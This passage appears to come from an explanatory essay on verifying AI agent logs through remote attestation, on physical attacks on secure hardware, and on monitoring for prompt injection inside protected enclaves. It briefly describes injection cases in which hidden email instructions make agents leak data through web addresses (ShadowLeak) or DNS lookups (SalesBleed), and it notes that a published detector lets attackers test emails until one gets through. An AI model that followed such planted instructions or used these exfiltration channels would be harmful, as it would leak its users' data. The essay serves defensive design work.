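Attestation helps address a problem that hash chains can't, which is that the software may never record some events. If outsiders have inspected the logging code and the attestation shows that this code ran, the vendor can't quietly use a version that skips some requests. The code may still contain a mistake like the one that left file names out of Copilot's audit log, though customers would have a chance to find it. The vendor could also delete the log or refuse to hand it over, but it couldn't pass off an altered log as complete, and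 a missing log would count against it.

With an attested measurement for each run, the shop could also tell whether its agent was still using the unfixed version on 1 March. If the vendor had kept that version, an auditor could run it again months later, although the model might respond differently to the same email.

### Attackers who can touch the machine

Remote attestation is reliable only if attackers cannot extract the secrets stored in the chip. In 2025 researchers demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and the chipmakers replied that their products are not designed to stop such attacks. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from the threats Omega protects against.

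That answer is reasonable for a customer worried about internet hackers, who can't touch the server, but less reassuring for one who wants evidence against the vendor, because the vendor or its cloud host has physical access to the machine. Someone who extracted a chip's secret signing key could produce a valid statement for software that never ran. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter's related concern that the manufacturer holds the keys and could be made to share access.

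Apple's design assumes that some attackers will have physical access. Apple photographs the components of its servers in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and checks the servers again when they arrive. An outside observer monitors the process. Apple also sends requests through another company's relay, which hides where they came from, so that an attacker who controls one server can't steer a particular person's requests to it.

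This last defence would be hard to copy for business agents. A PCC request doesn't have to identify the user, but the shop's agent has to log in to the shop's mailbox, and that login identifies whose data the server is handling.

### Hiding data from the vendor while still catching attacks

The better a system hides customers' data from the vendor, the less the vendor can see of an attack. OpenAI monitored ChatGPT agent for hidden instructions. It also connected its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, partly through stolen credentials in files the agents had saved. Its investigators would not have found those files on servers that deleted everything after each request. The vendor might also fail to notice a customer using an agent to attack someone else.

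One solution is to do the monitoring inside the protected area. Google already runs a safety filter there that checks the model's responses against its policies before they reach the user. The vendor of a business agent could add a detector for hidden instructions in the same way. Publishing the detector's code would let outsiders confirm that it doesn't copy customers' data, but attackers could then test emails against it on their own machines until one got through. The vendor might reasonably show the detector only to an auditor and publish its measurement.

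The vendor also needs some information to leave the protected area, or it can't warn other customers. PCC lets out only a fixed set of reviewed data fields. For an agent, releasing the address of each website it contacted would be a mistake, because ShadowLeak put an employee's details in the web address itself. Even the website's name can carry stolen data, as when SalesBleed hid information in DNS lookups.

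A safer method is to search the logs inside the protected area for an attacker's website and release only the names of the customers whose agents contacted it. The measured code would have to restrict these searches to website names and notify the customer of each search. Otherwise the vendor could use the same tool to find out which customers had written to a particular person.
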